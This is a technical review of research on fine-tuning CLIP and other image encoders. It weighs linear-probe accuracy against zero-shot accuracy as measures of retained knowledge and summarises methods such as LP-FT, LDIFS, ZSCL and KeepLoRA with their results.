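*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is an influential earlier account of how fine-tuning affects the features of image models in general. Its central claim is that fine-tuning changes features in the directions that the target data cover but not in others.

The proof uses a two-layer linear network, which computes features Bx from an input x and then a prediction v·(Bx). With training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and correct answers in Y, the squared loss has the gradient

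∇_B L = 2v (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ X

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient has no effect on Bu and the features in that direction never change. This follows from the simplest form of the step formula above. For a linear encoder, a step on x moves the features of x′ in proportion to x·x′, which is zero when the two inputs are orthogonal.

A small example shows why uneven movement causes errors. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 1. In every training input, x₂ is 0. Training only the head gives v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning raises both v and the feature's weight on x₁. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the two equal, so both stop at √2, where their product is 2. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.41x₂,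 which fits the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version under several assumptions:

- The network is linear and training uses the squared loss with vanishingly small steps.
- The pretrained features are close to ideal ones, up to a rotation.
- The training inputs span only part of the input space, and the test inputs reach outside that part.
- The head starts from random values or zero, so it is far from the right answer.

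Under these conditions, if the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning gives higher error outside the training span than training a head on frozen features. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. Starting with a better head does help, because the features then change less. This suggests a method that Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, which first trains the head with the encoder frozen and then fine-tunes everything.

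They tested the prediction on ten datasets that keep the target classes but change the images, for example from sketches to photographs. The models included CLIP and encoders trained without text. Average results were as follows:

| Method | Target distribution | Changed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

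Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten changed datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely resemble the original data, which fits the theory. Even when the changed datasets were used to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen encoder.

The pattern did not hold on two datasets in later tests by Goyal and colleagues. Full fine-tuning beat a trained head on frozen features by 3.9 points on pictures from new wildlife cameras and by 8.7 points on satellite images from the hardest region. CLIP's zero-shot performance was poor on both datasets, so the assumption that its pretrained features are good may have been wrong there.

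The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy results. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved on Living-17, a set of animal pictures. The average distance was 0.0188 for images from the target distribution and 0.0167 for images from outside it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but features of the outside images moved almost 90% as far, so fine-tuning a deep network evidently changes the features of unfamiliar images too. LP-FT reduced both distances to about 0.001, which is consistent with the claim that a good initial head limits movement.

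The theory also describes a different failure from the one on RESISC45. In the theory, the classifier adapts to the features that moved during fine-tuning and then does badly on those that didn't. A zero-shot classifier with frozen text embeddings still fits the features as they were before fine-tuning, so it does badly on images whose features moved. Under the strict version of the theory, the features of images orthogonal to the target images don't move, so zero-shot accuracy on a dataset of such images would not fall.

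Looking different from the fine-tuning images seems to give real datasets little protection. Fine-tuning CLIP on house numbers badly damaged its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, even though the two sets of pictures look nothing alike. Even very different pictures share edges, colours and textures, which the same weights process.

### Measuring the rotation

Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, tracked how the embeddings moved during continued training. They first trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They then divided Flickr30K, another such set, into five random parts and trained the model on one part after another, updating both encoders with the contrastive loss.

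After each phase, they tested how well the model could still match COCO images with captions. The measure was recall at 1, the share of cases in which the top-ranked match is correct. They also trained a linear probe on ImageNet:

| Test | Before the five phases | After the five phases | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, image to text | 14.7% | 6.1% | 41% |
| COCO, text to image | 10.6% | 4.7% | 44% |
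| ImageNet linear probe | 30.1% | 28.1% | 93% |

Image-to-text recall on Flickr30K rose only from 16.9% to 20.6%. A model trained on both datasets at once reached 16.1% on COCO and 30.1% on Flickr30K, so the loss came from the order of training and not from a conflict between the datasets.

To see what had happened to the embeddings, Ni and colleagues measured two kinds of angle on 5,000 COCO test images. The first was the angle between two different images, before and after training, which shows whether the images kept their arrangement. The second was the angle between an image's old embedding and its new one, which shows how far that image turned. They repeated both measurements for the captions. Over all five phases, the results were:

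| | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose angle changed by 10° or less | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| Pairs whose angle changed by more than 20° | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Embeddings that turned by more than 30° | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Within each phase, the embeddings of more than 90% of images also rotated by over 25°. Ni and colleagues conclude that the space of image embeddings rotated as a whole while its internal arrangement changed only slowly. This resembles the rotation in the cat and dog example, which a new probe can undo completely but a fixed text classifier cannot.

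The pair angles are weaker evidence for this than they look, because in a space with many dimensions, most unrelated images lie at roughly similar angles to one another. If those angles had a standard deviation of 8°, about 62% of pairs would change by less than 10° even if training had shuffled the images at random. The probe result is better evidence that the useful structure survived, since a random shuffle would have destroyed the probe's accuracy.

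Because both encoders were trainable, rotation alone doesn't explain the drop in recall. If the image and caption embeddings had undergone the same rotation, every similarity between them would have stayed the same. The contrastive loss doesn't penalize such a joint rotation, which may be why the angles grew so large. The drop must come from a mismatch between the two movements. Ni and colleagues point out that image embeddings typically rotated further than caption embeddings in each phase.

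A more direct measure is the change in the angle between image and caption for pairs that the model had once matched correctly. Over the five phases, this angle changed by more than 10° in 34% of those pairs. A much smaller change can be enough to alter CLIP's answer, as in the snake example.

Ni and colleagues then added a loss term that preserves the old model's similarities between images and texts. The term is computed on the new training data, so it doesn't require the old images. With this method, called Mod-X, COCO image-to-text recall ended at 14.5%, almost where it began, and recall on Flickr30K reached 27.9%. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose to 32.0%, so the model could still learn while preserving the match between images and text.

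The probe and the retrieval test used different datasets, so part of the contrast between the two scores may come from the images. The model was also small, and it initially found the right COCO caption for only one image in seven. Its training used the same high learning rate throughout. A model trained on 400 million pairs might behave differently.

Ni and colleagues repeated the angle measurements while training OpenAI's pretrained ViT-B/32 on online shopping images and descriptions, with a learning rate 500 times lower. The features of more than 70% of the COCO test images still rotated by over 30°, while those of most captions rotated by less. Large rotations can therefore also occur when training starts from a pretrained model, though both encoders were again being trained.

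### Drift with a frozen text encoder

Xia's experiments are closer to the RESISC45 case because they start from a pretrained ViT-B/32 and keep the text encoder frozen. Xia fine-tuned the model on satellite images and on pet breeds, using full fine-tuning and LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds, for 48 runs in total. Xia then measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 as the held-out test.

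With full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest learning rate to 3.7% at the highest. Retention also depended on which layers were trained. Training only the last block of the encoder at a high rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, but retention was 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. The total change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning will disturb the features of other images.

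Xia also measured embedding drift, defined as 1 minus the cosine between an image's old and new embeddings, on about 200 unlabelled images from the target dataset. Runs with more drift had lower retention on CIFAR-100, with a rank correlation of −0.92. The correlation was −0.94 in a further 48 runs on textures and traffic signs. Drift on the target images thus predicts damage to images not used in training, as one would expect if updates to shared weights affect both. The evidence is correlational, and a high learning rate could increase both drift and damage.

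Another measure in the same study tests whether the drift is mainly a rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among images in two models, and rotating the features does not affect it. If fine-tuning only rotated the features, CKA would stay at 1 in every run and could not predict retention. Instead, its rank correlation with retention across the 48 runs was 0.96, about as strong as that of embedding drift. In the runs that lost the most zero-shot accuracy, fine-tuning had also changed how the features were arranged relative to one another, at least among the target images and on average over the encoder's twelve blocks. Fine-tuning has to rearrange the features somewhat to separate the target classes, and this need not make the held-out classes harder for a probe to separate.

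## The case for linear probes as the measure of retained knowledge

Researchers who judge a fine-tuned encoder by its probe accuracy hold that it still recognises any classes its features can separate. If the text classifier fails on those classes, they argue, it is because the classifier still matches the features as they were before fine-tuning.

### Forgetting at the output and in the features

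The argument comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. A typical network in this field has a shared encoder and a separate head for each task. Training on a second task changes the encoder but not the first head, and accuracy on the first task can collapse, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, pointed out that such a collapse need not mean the encoder has lost anything. Suppose training on the second task only shuffled the order of the features. The old head would fail because it would apply its weights to the wrong features, but the features would still contain all the information. A shuffle is one of the invertible maps that a retrained probe can undo.

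Let f₁ be the encoder before the second task and f₂ the encoder after it. Let W₁ and W₂ be the best linear classifiers for the first task on the features of each. Forgetting at the output is then

accuracy(W₁f₁) − accuracy(W₁f₂)

because the old classifier stays in place. (In practice it is the head that the network learned along with its features.) Davari and colleagues define representation forgetting as

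accuracy(W₁f₁) − accuracy(W₂f₂)

which allows a new classifier for the new features.

In one experiment, a ResNet was trained on two tasks from CIFAR-10, one after the other. Its accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.64%. The accuracy of a probe on the network's last block fell only from 85.82% to 80.10%, so training a new classifier recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Probes on the first two blocks improved by about a percentage point, which indicates that the damage was in the later layers.

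Earlier work on the same setup found a CKA of only 0.22 between the last block's features before and after the second task. The pattern of similarities among images had therefore changed a great deal, but the classes remained almost as separable as before. So in Xia's CLIP experiments, where low CKA went with low zero-shot accuracy, a probe might still have done well on the encoders with low CKA.

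The gap between the old head and a new probe also appeared with larger datasets and longer sequences:

| Training sequence | First-task accuracy when learned | Old head at the end | New probe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then bird species | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, then indoor scenes | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| Ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |

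The features got worse in these experiments, most of all in the ten-task sequence, but by much less than the old head's accuracy suggested. The old head's accuracy also barely reflected the effect of model size. Making the CIFAR-100 network four times as wide raised the old head's final accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 21.2%, while the probe's rose from 64.8% to 70.5%.

Methods that prevent forgetting show a smaller advantage when measured with linear probes. Learning without Forgetting, for example, trains the network to keep producing its old outputs while it learns the new task. After the bird task, its ImageNet accuracy was 12.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning's with the old head but only 2.7 points higher with a new probe, so most of its benefit came from keeping the features matched to the old head.

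Davari and colleagues also tried a much simpler readout than a probe, averaging the features of five stored images per class and assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48.0% accuracy on the first of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 20.8% for the old head after plain fine-tuning. However, the two figures come from different encoders. They trained the encoder used for the class averages with a loss that pulls images of the same class together.

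These experiments test retention more directly than experiments on CLIP because the probe uses the same labelled images from which the encoder first learned the task, whereas a probe on a fine-tuned CLIP model uses labels that pretraining never supplied. The model also never has to choose between old and new classes in these experiments, and Davari and colleagues caution that accuracy on old tasks may not capture everything a model retains. Still, Ni and colleagues saw a similar contrast in continued CLIP training, where the probe kept 93% of its accuracy while retrieval lost more than half.

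### Concept forgetting and ΔLP

Mukhoti and colleagues apply the argument to CLIP. They consider both scores good indicators of the model's knowledge before fine-tuning. When fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, they prefer the probe, because a model with separable features is "still able to recognize concepts" in the dataset even if those features no longer match the text embeddings.

Concept forgetting is the loss, during fine-tuning, of a model's ability to recognize classes outside the target dataset. It closely resembles catastrophic forgetting but is harder to measure. A researcher who fine-tunes an ImageNet classifier can test it on ImageNet again. Outsiders often cannot obtain the pretraining data of models like CLIP, so they have to use smaller datasets to sample what the model knew.

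For a held-out dataset D, the measure is

ΔLP(D) = A(f, D) − A(f₀, D)

where A is linear-probe accuracy, f is the fine-tuned image encoder and f₀ is the pretrained one. A negative value indicates concept forgetting, and a positive value indicates that fine-tuning has made the features more useful for D.

Subtracting the fine-tuned encoder's probe accuracy from the original encoder's removes part of what the probe contributes. Both probes are trained on the same labelled images with the same procedure, so a difference in their accuracy has to come from the encoders. However, a probe trained with many labels may make up for some of what an encoder has lost.

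ΔLP has the practical advantage of working on models without a text encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned several kinds of image encoder on ImageNet and averaged ΔLP over five other datasets. Standard fine-tuning lowered probe accuracy by 2.92 points for CLIP's ViT-B/16, by 2.71 for a DINOv2 model of similar size, and by 5.10 for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of images. The last two models were never aligned with text, so fine-tuning must have damaged their features. Larger models of each kind lost less.

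### What the probe finds

Their main test used CLIP's ViT-B/32, six fine-tuning methods and ten datasets. The datasets include car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, ImageNet, and the satellite images and house numbers from the earlier examples. They fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset with each method, then measured ΔLP on the other datasets.

Two of the methods use L2SP, a penalty that keeps the image encoder's weights close to their pretrained values. It adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ stands for the current weights, θ₀ for the pretrained ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other four are FLYP, a version of FLYP with cross-entropy loss, standard fine-tuning with a head that starts from the text embeddings, and LP-FT, in which the head starts as a trained probe. Average ΔLP, in points, was as follows:

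| Method | Fine-tuned on EuroSAT | Fine-tuned on SVHN | Fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | −6.70 | −10.74 | −1.60 |
| FLYP with cross-entropy | −5.44 | −10.40 | −1.39 |
| Standard fine-tuning | −5.72 | −11.12 | −1.26 |
| LP-FT | −3.75 | −8.73 | −0.87 |
| L2SP, head from text | −2.58 | −2.78 | −0.24 |
| L2SP, head from probe | −0.85 | −2.11 | −0.10 |

The averages for EuroSAT and SVHN cover eight held-out datasets, and those for ImageNet cover seven. Standard fine-tuning on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, lowered average linear-probe accuracy almost nine times as much as standard fine-tuning on ImageNet. FLYP was among the worst methods in this table, although it had protected accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet in tests by Goyal and colleagues. Those tests changed the pictures but kept the same classes, whereas ΔLP measures the change in linear-probe accuracy on datasets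 that the model was not fine-tuned on.

The appendix also lists the change in zero-shot accuracy for every model. After standard fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the two scores changed by these amounts:

| Held-out dataset | Zero-shot change (points) | ΔLP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | −12.34 | −7.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | −17.99 | −5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −24.64 | −9.78 |
| Textures | −7.13 | −5.85 |
| Traffic signs | −6.39 | −8.39 |
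| MNIST | −7.76 | −1.32 |
| RESISC45 | −28.44 | −2.16 |
| SVHN | −14.24 | −5.12 |

Zero-shot accuracy fell by 14.9 points on average and probe accuracy by 5.7, so a good part of the zero-shot loss corresponds to features that had become less separable. On traffic signs, probe accuracy fell more than zero-shot accuracy. The appendix's training curves for EuroSAT, traffic signs and house numbers also show both scores broadly falling on held-out data as fine-tuning continues. A researcher using only the probe would still have concluded that ordinary fine-tuning does real harm.

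RESISC45 has by far the widest gap in the table, so the opening example is an extreme case. The gap may be so wide because RESISC45 resembles EuroSAT. Both consist of images taken from above, so fine-tuning on EuroSAT should move RESISC45 features a long way. Learning to tell landscapes apart may also have kept those features useful for telling other aerial scenes apart. If so, some of the probe's high accuracy would reflect what the encoder learned from EuroSAT rather than what it kept from pretraining.

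### Evidence that the text classifier goes stale

Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate their misalignment argument with a drawing of what could happen, but they don't follow it with a measurement of how the features moved relative to the text embeddings.

A comparison in their appendix supports the argument better. It concerns accuracy on the target dataset itself, for two versions of fine-tuning that differ only in how the head starts:

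| Target dataset | Zero-shot gain, head from text | Zero-shot gain, head from probe | Probe gain, head from text | Probe gain, head from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | +52.37 | +30.93 | +3.20 | +3.31 |
| Traffic signs | +66.10 | +18.42 | +11.96 | +11.90 |
| MNIST | +51.28 | +21.34 | +1.02 | +0.98 |
| RESISC45 | +35.10 | +13.65 | +3.90 | +3.68 |

The two versions have almost identical probe accuracy, although their zero-shot accuracy differs by 21 to 48 points. Both EuroSAT encoders reach nearly 99% with a probe trained on 19,600 labelled pictures of landscapes, so it would be odd to say that one knows much less about landscapes than the other.

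Zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy probably diverge because fine-tuning pulls image features toward the head's weight vectors. A probe's weight vectors can separate the classes as well as the text embeddings do, even if they point in different directions.

This is good evidence that zero-shot accuracy can understate how well the features separate classes. But it comes from datasets the encoder had just been trained on, so it does not test whether the encoder retains classes it learned in pretraining.

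### Penalising feature drift

The success of L2SP suggested to Mukhoti and colleagues that a model forgets less if it stays close to its pretrained version. Distance between weights is a crude way to measure closeness, because two networks with very different weights can produce similar features. They therefore designed LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), which penalises feature drift directly. Its loss is

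cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

where x₁ to x_N are the target training images, Φ₀ gives an image's features in the pretrained encoder, and Φ gives them in the encoder under training. They set λ to 10. Φ joins features from five points along the network, each scaled to length 1, into one vector of 192,000 numbers.

With a head initialized as a linear probe, average ΔLP was +1.32 after fine-tuning on EuroSAT and −0.29 after fine-tuning on SVHN (house numbers), compared with −5.72 and −11.12 for standard fine-tuning. Target accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.22% instead of 98.76% on EuroSAT and 96.95% instead of 97.3% on SVHN. Although the penalty uses only target images, it also kept the features of CIFAR and traffic-sign images close to what they were before fine-tuning.

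An average ΔLP near zero can hide losses on individual datasets. After fine-tuning on house numbers with LDIFS, probe accuracy rose by 6.23 points on traffic signs but fell by 2.89 on car models and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Without the traffic signs, the average would have been about −1.2. Judging whether a model has kept a particular ability therefore requires the ΔLP for a relevant dataset.

Penalising drift in the last layer alone worked much less well. When Mukhoti and colleagues tried this on EuroSAT, the features as a whole still drifted and the model forgot more. They conclude that earlier layers can also hold what the model learned in pretraining. The choice of images may matter too, because the last-layer features for EuroSAT's ten kinds of landscape could stay roughly in place while changes in earlier layers altered the features of other images.

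LDIFS also reduced forgetting when one model is fine-tuned on several datasets in turn. For such sequences, ΔLP is the final probe accuracy minus the best accuracy that any earlier version of the model reached. After training on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and RESISC45, standard fine-tuning had an average ΔLP of −5.08 on six other datasets. Retraining at each step on all the data seen so far barely helped (−4.74), because those data do nothing to preserve what the model knows about other classes. With LDIFS, the average was +0.10.

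LDIFS succeeds whether retained knowledge is measured by linear-probe or zero-shot accuracy. The two scores diverge when features move, and LDIFS is designed to prevent that movement. When features stay in place, the text embeddings can still classify them. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT with LDIFS, zero-shot accuracy on the eight held-out datasets rose by an average of 2.1 points.

A later method, *Proxy-FDA* (2025), also measures forgetting by ΔLP, but its experiments cast doubt on the distance that LDIFS penalises. ΔLP correlated more strongly with a distance between whole feature distributions than with the average distance that individual features moved. This fits the reasoning behind the probe, since features that move a long way together can remain separable.

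### Class averages late in training

More recent evidence comes from a readout that requires no training. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) averaged the image embeddings of each class and assigned every image to the class with the nearest average, leaving that image out of its own class's average. Unlike a probe, this readout cannot learn to give more weight to useful directions, so it does well only if the images of each class already lie close together. It needs labels for the held-out images, so the researchers describe it as a diagnostic and not as something the model can do by itself.

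They fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on photographs of 200 bird species and tested it on 348 other classes of bird. One text-based test used class names, as in ordinary zero-shot classification. The other used descriptions without names, such as a bird with a bright yellow belly and a black cap. Their training recipe processed names and descriptions separately and left out the name's contribution at random, to make the model learn from the descriptions. Accuracy on the 348 held-out classes developed as follows:

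| Readout | Before fine-tuning | Epoch 20 | Epoch 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | about 83% | 76.1% | 70.8% |
| Descriptions without names | 13.9% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Image class averages | 90.9% | 90.6% | 88.4% |

A developer would normally keep the checkpoint from epoch 60 because it had the best class-name accuracy on the target birds. By then, the model had lost about 12 points on the held-out birds with class names, but only 2.5 with image averages. It had also gained and then mostly lost an ability to match birds to descriptions. Onda and colleagues interpret the late decline as reduced access to visual information through text, with most of that information still present.

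The class names support this interpretation more clearly than the descriptions do. Between epochs 20 and 60, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with descriptions and by 2.2 points with image averages. The relative difference is much larger, because accuracy with descriptions lost 18% of its epoch-20 value and accuracy with image averages lost only 2%. But much of the 3.1-point loss could overlap with the loss in the image features.

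Both encoders changed in this run, so Onda and colleagues combined the image encoder from one checkpoint with the text encoder from the other. Using the late image encoder with the early text encoder lowered accuracy with descriptions from 17.63% to 15.15%. The reverse combination lowered it only to 17.09%, so most of the decline came from the image encoder. The same swap gave mostly unclear results in three other runs.

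In a separate control run, closer to the RESISC45 case, Onda and colleagues froze the entire text encoder and fine-tuned the image encoder on the names and descriptions together. They confirmed that the text embeddings stayed bit-for-bit identical, so any change in accuracy had to come from the image encoder. Between epochs 20 and 75, accuracy on the held-out birds fell by 9.9 points with class names and by 2.6 points with descriptions. Accuracy with image averages fell from 91.2% to 88.0%.

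As the stale-classifier argument predicts, the fixed text classifier built from class names lost about three times as much accuracy as an image-based readout of the same encoder. The results for descriptions fit the argument less well, because descriptions lost no more points than the image averages did.

To examine the margins behind these errors, Onda and colleagues found the wrong description most similar to each image at epoch 20 of the main run and followed that description to epoch 60. On average, similarity to the correct description rose by 0.0044 and similarity to the wrong one rose by 0.0080, so the margin shrank by 0.0036.

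It is important to measure the margin against the same wrong description at every checkpoint. Choosing the most similar wrong description anew each time makes the margin seem to shrink by 0.0125, but this can happen merely because similarities have spread out. With the text encoder frozen, tracking the same wrong description showed no clear change in the margin, while the same test on class names showed it shrinking by 0.0049. Late losses therefore don't all involve the same movement of the embeddings.

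Changes in how widely a class's images spread in feature space, or in how many dimensions they effectively occupied, were also not reliably related to which classes lost accuracy with descriptions. One measure of alignment was weakly related, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.33. The experiments support a difference between text-based and image-based readouts, but they do not identify the drift that causes it.

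The image-average results come from two training runs, one for each recipe, on the same pretrained model and the same birds. The confidence intervals for the margins therefore reflect variation among bird classes, not among repeated runs. The late decline has been seen more widely. Across six pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with four recipes, accuracy with descriptions on other, more specialised datasets peaked before the chosen checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases. Onda and colleagues did not report image averages for those models, so the features may have deteriorated more there.

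## The case for zero-shot accuracy as the measure of retained capability

CLIP's main advantage over earlier image classifiers is that a user can name new classes in words and get predictions without labelling any pictures. Researchers who judge a fine-tuned model by its zero-shot accuracy think fine-tuning should preserve this ability. If the model can no longer connect pictures of stadiums with the word "stadium", they count that as a loss, however well its features still separate stadiums from other scenes.

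### What a user without labels can do

Fine-tuning the encoder on EuroSAT steeply lowered its zero-shot accuracy on RESISC45, which is the accuracy someone gets with only the names of the 45 scene classes. Getting the probe's high accuracy requires thousands of labelled pictures of those scenes, and anyone who has them could do slightly better by training the same probe on the original encoder.

The probe's training labels also supply information that the features may lack, namely which group of images belongs to which class. Suppose an encoder sorts the RESISC45 images into 45 perfectly separate groups, one per class, but places the groups at random relative to the text embeddings. A probe would score 100%, but the text classifier would score close to chance, because the text embedding for "stadium" would be no more likely to lie near the stadium images than near any other group.

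There are 45! ways to assign 45 names to 45 groups, so identifying the right one takes about 186 bits of information. One labelled image per group would provide that, which helps to explain why defenders of the probe consider the loss small. But CLIP's text encoder accepts any phrase, and a probe can make up for the loss only on classes that have labelled images, so every new set of classes needs new labels.

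On this view, the ability to match words to images depends on the relation between the two encoders. Fine-tuning can destroy that relation even if the text encoder stays frozen and the image encoder still groups images sensibly. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, two encoders fine-tuned on EuroSAT had almost the same probe accuracy on it, but the gain in zero-shot accuracy was 21 points larger for one than for the other. An advocate of zero-shot accuracy would call the encoder with the larger gain more capable because it is better at matching landscapes to their names, even though both can tell the landscapes apart.

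Work on continual learning often assumes this position. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *KeepLoRA* that losing pretrained knowledge "erodes the core value" of vision-language models, and they measure the loss by accuracy on datasets the model has not yet trained on. *Mind the Gap* (2025, not the 2022 modality gap paper of the same title) argues that the size of the modality gap reflects pretrained knowledge. In its experiments, cross-entropy training widened the gap while accuracy fell, and a loss that pulled images directly toward their texts narrowed the gap but also caused forgetting. The paper therefore recommends keeping the gap roughly stable, but the fact that the gap and accuracy changed together does not show that one caused the other.

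### Learning eleven datasets in sequence

The usual test of this ability is Multi-domain Task Incremental Learning (MTIL), a benchmark from Zheng, Ma and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*. They wanted to train CLIP on one subject after another without damaging its predictions on everything else. MTIL has eleven datasets with 1,201 classes in total, covering subjects such as aircraft, textures, flowers, food, handwritten digits and car models.

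They trained a ViT-B/16 CLIP model for 1,000 steps on each dataset in alphabetical order, using the similarities between images and class descriptions as the class scores. All the weights could change, including those of the text encoder. After each dataset, they tested the model on all eleven datasets.

Let a(s, i) be the accuracy on dataset i after training on the first s datasets. For each dataset, Zheng and colleagues average the accuracies measured before the model trained on it:

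Tᵢ = [a(1, i) + a(2, i) + … + a(i − 1, i)] / (i − 1)

The Transfer metric is the mean of T₂ to T₁₁. It excludes the first dataset because the model trains on it straight away. Every value in the average is a zero-shot accuracy on a held-out dataset, so a fall in Transfer measures how much training on some subjects harms recognition of others.

Unmodified CLIP has a Transfer score of 69.4, and plain training on one dataset after another lowered it to 44.6. Average accuracy on car models fell from 64.7% to 20.5%, and on flowers from 71.0% to 35.0%. With the datasets in a second, random order, Transfer fell from 65.4 to 46.6.

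A companion metric, Last, is the average accuracy on all eleven datasets at the end of training. Plain training raised it from 65.3 to 77.3. Someone who looked only at the datasets the model had trained on would have seen a clear improvement.

### Preserving similarities or preserving features

Zheng and colleagues then added a second loss that kept the model close to the original CLIP on a set of reference images. In this comparison, the reference set consisted of 100,000 ImageNet images, with texts made from the ImageNet class names, and nothing else restrained the weights:

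| What the added loss preserved | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain training) | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| The features themselves | 47.6 | 77.1 |
| Each image's similarities to the texts | 56.5 | 82.1 |
| Each text's similarities to the images | 56.7 | 82.6 |
| Both sets of similarities | 56.8 | 83.0 |

Penalising how far the features moved recovered 3.0 of the 24.8 lost points, while preserving the image-text similarities recovered 12.2. The second approach is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The original CLIP turns an image's similarities to the texts into probabilities, and the loss rises when the new model's probabilities differ from them.

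The geometry suggests why preserving similarities worked better. If images and texts rotate together, every similarity stays the same, so the distillation loss doesn't change, but a distance penalty increases. A distance penalty can also be very small for a movement that changes the model's answer. In the snake example, moving the embedding by about 0.027 toward "turtle" would change the answer but add only about 0.0007 to the squared distance. The distillation loss would change much more, because CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities.

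The choice of texts matters too. With the same ImageNet images, Transfer depended on the texts as follows:

| Texts used for distillation | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Class names of the current dataset | 51.8 |
| Class names of all datasets so far | 54.0 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 56.8 |
| 1,000 random sentences built from CLIP's vocabulary | 58.7 |
| 13,000 sentences from image captions | 58.9 |

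The random sentences didn't describe any of the images, yet they worked better than the correct class names, likely because they point in more varied directions. Ten class names fix an image's position along at most nine directions in the shared space, and the image can drift freely in the others. A large and varied set of texts leaves much less room for drift.

These results suggest that much of the lost Transfer comes from a broken match between images and text. A distance penalty can still work, though. When Mukhoti and colleagues used one called LDIFS on EuroSAT, zero-shot accuracy on held-out datasets rose slightly. They froze the text encoder, which Zheng and colleagues did not, so keeping the image features close to their original values was enough to preserve the match.

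Their full method, ZSCL, also restrains the weights. With the caption sentences, distillation alone gave a Transfer score of 58.9. Adding a penalty on the squared change in the weights raised the score to 67.6, and averaging the weights over the course of training raised it to 68.1, only 1.3 points below unmodified CLIP. The weight penalty uses no text and is essentially the L2SP penalty that protected probe accuracy in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, so restraining the weights can help by either measure. The Transfer score alone cannot show how much of the original 24.8-point loss came from features becoming less separable.

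### Transfer scores in 2026

Researchers still use the metric, and several methods now match or slightly exceed unmodified CLIP on it. The main KeepLoRA method, which adds its updates to the model's existing weights, has a Transfer score of 69.0, compared with 58.3 for plain LoRA on the same benchmark.

Luo and colleagues designed KeepLoRA after splitting CLIP's attention weights into components ordered by size. When they kept only the largest components, accuracy on general datasets held up, but accuracy on most specialised ones dropped sharply. They concluded that the largest components hold general knowledge, so KeepLoRA restricts new updates to directions orthogonal to them. It also avoids the main feature directions of the datasets the model has already learned.

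Their ablation suggests that avoiding those feature directions matters more than protecting the large weight components. Transfer rose from 65.0 with neither restriction to 65.9 when the large weight components were protected and 68.1 when the feature directions were. Held-out images probably share many of those directions, so an update that avoids them would probably disturb held-out features less too.

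A score averaged across datasets can be close to unmodified CLIP's even when accuracy has fallen on some of them. With KeepLoRA, accuracy on handwritten digits before training on them averaged 64.8%, compared with 59.4% for unmodified CLIP. On car models, it averaged 59.5%, compared with 64.7%. The gain on digits offsets the loss on cars in the overall score, but it doesn't help a user who wants to identify cars.

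Averaging over time can also hide losses. Under ZSCL, accuracy on digits fell to 53.6% after the first dataset and later rose to 67.6%. The average, 61.8%, looks like an improvement on CLIP. *TASSO* (2026) uses a stricter measure. It takes the largest drop below the pretrained model's accuracy on each future dataset, then averages those drops. For digits under ZSCL, the largest drop would be 5.8 points.

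Some methods get a high Transfer score by not using the adapted model on unfamiliar images. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Vision-Language Models via Task Subspace Projection and Dynamic LoRA*, compare each test image's original CLIP features with the main feature directions of every dataset learned so far. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.96 for some dataset, the image goes to the module trained on that dataset; otherwise, it goes to the original CLIP. Their Transfer score is 69.4, the same as unmodified CLIP's, but it mostly reflects how well the system detects unfamiliar images and is little evidence of what the adapted encoder has kept. Users may still find this arrangement satisfactory.

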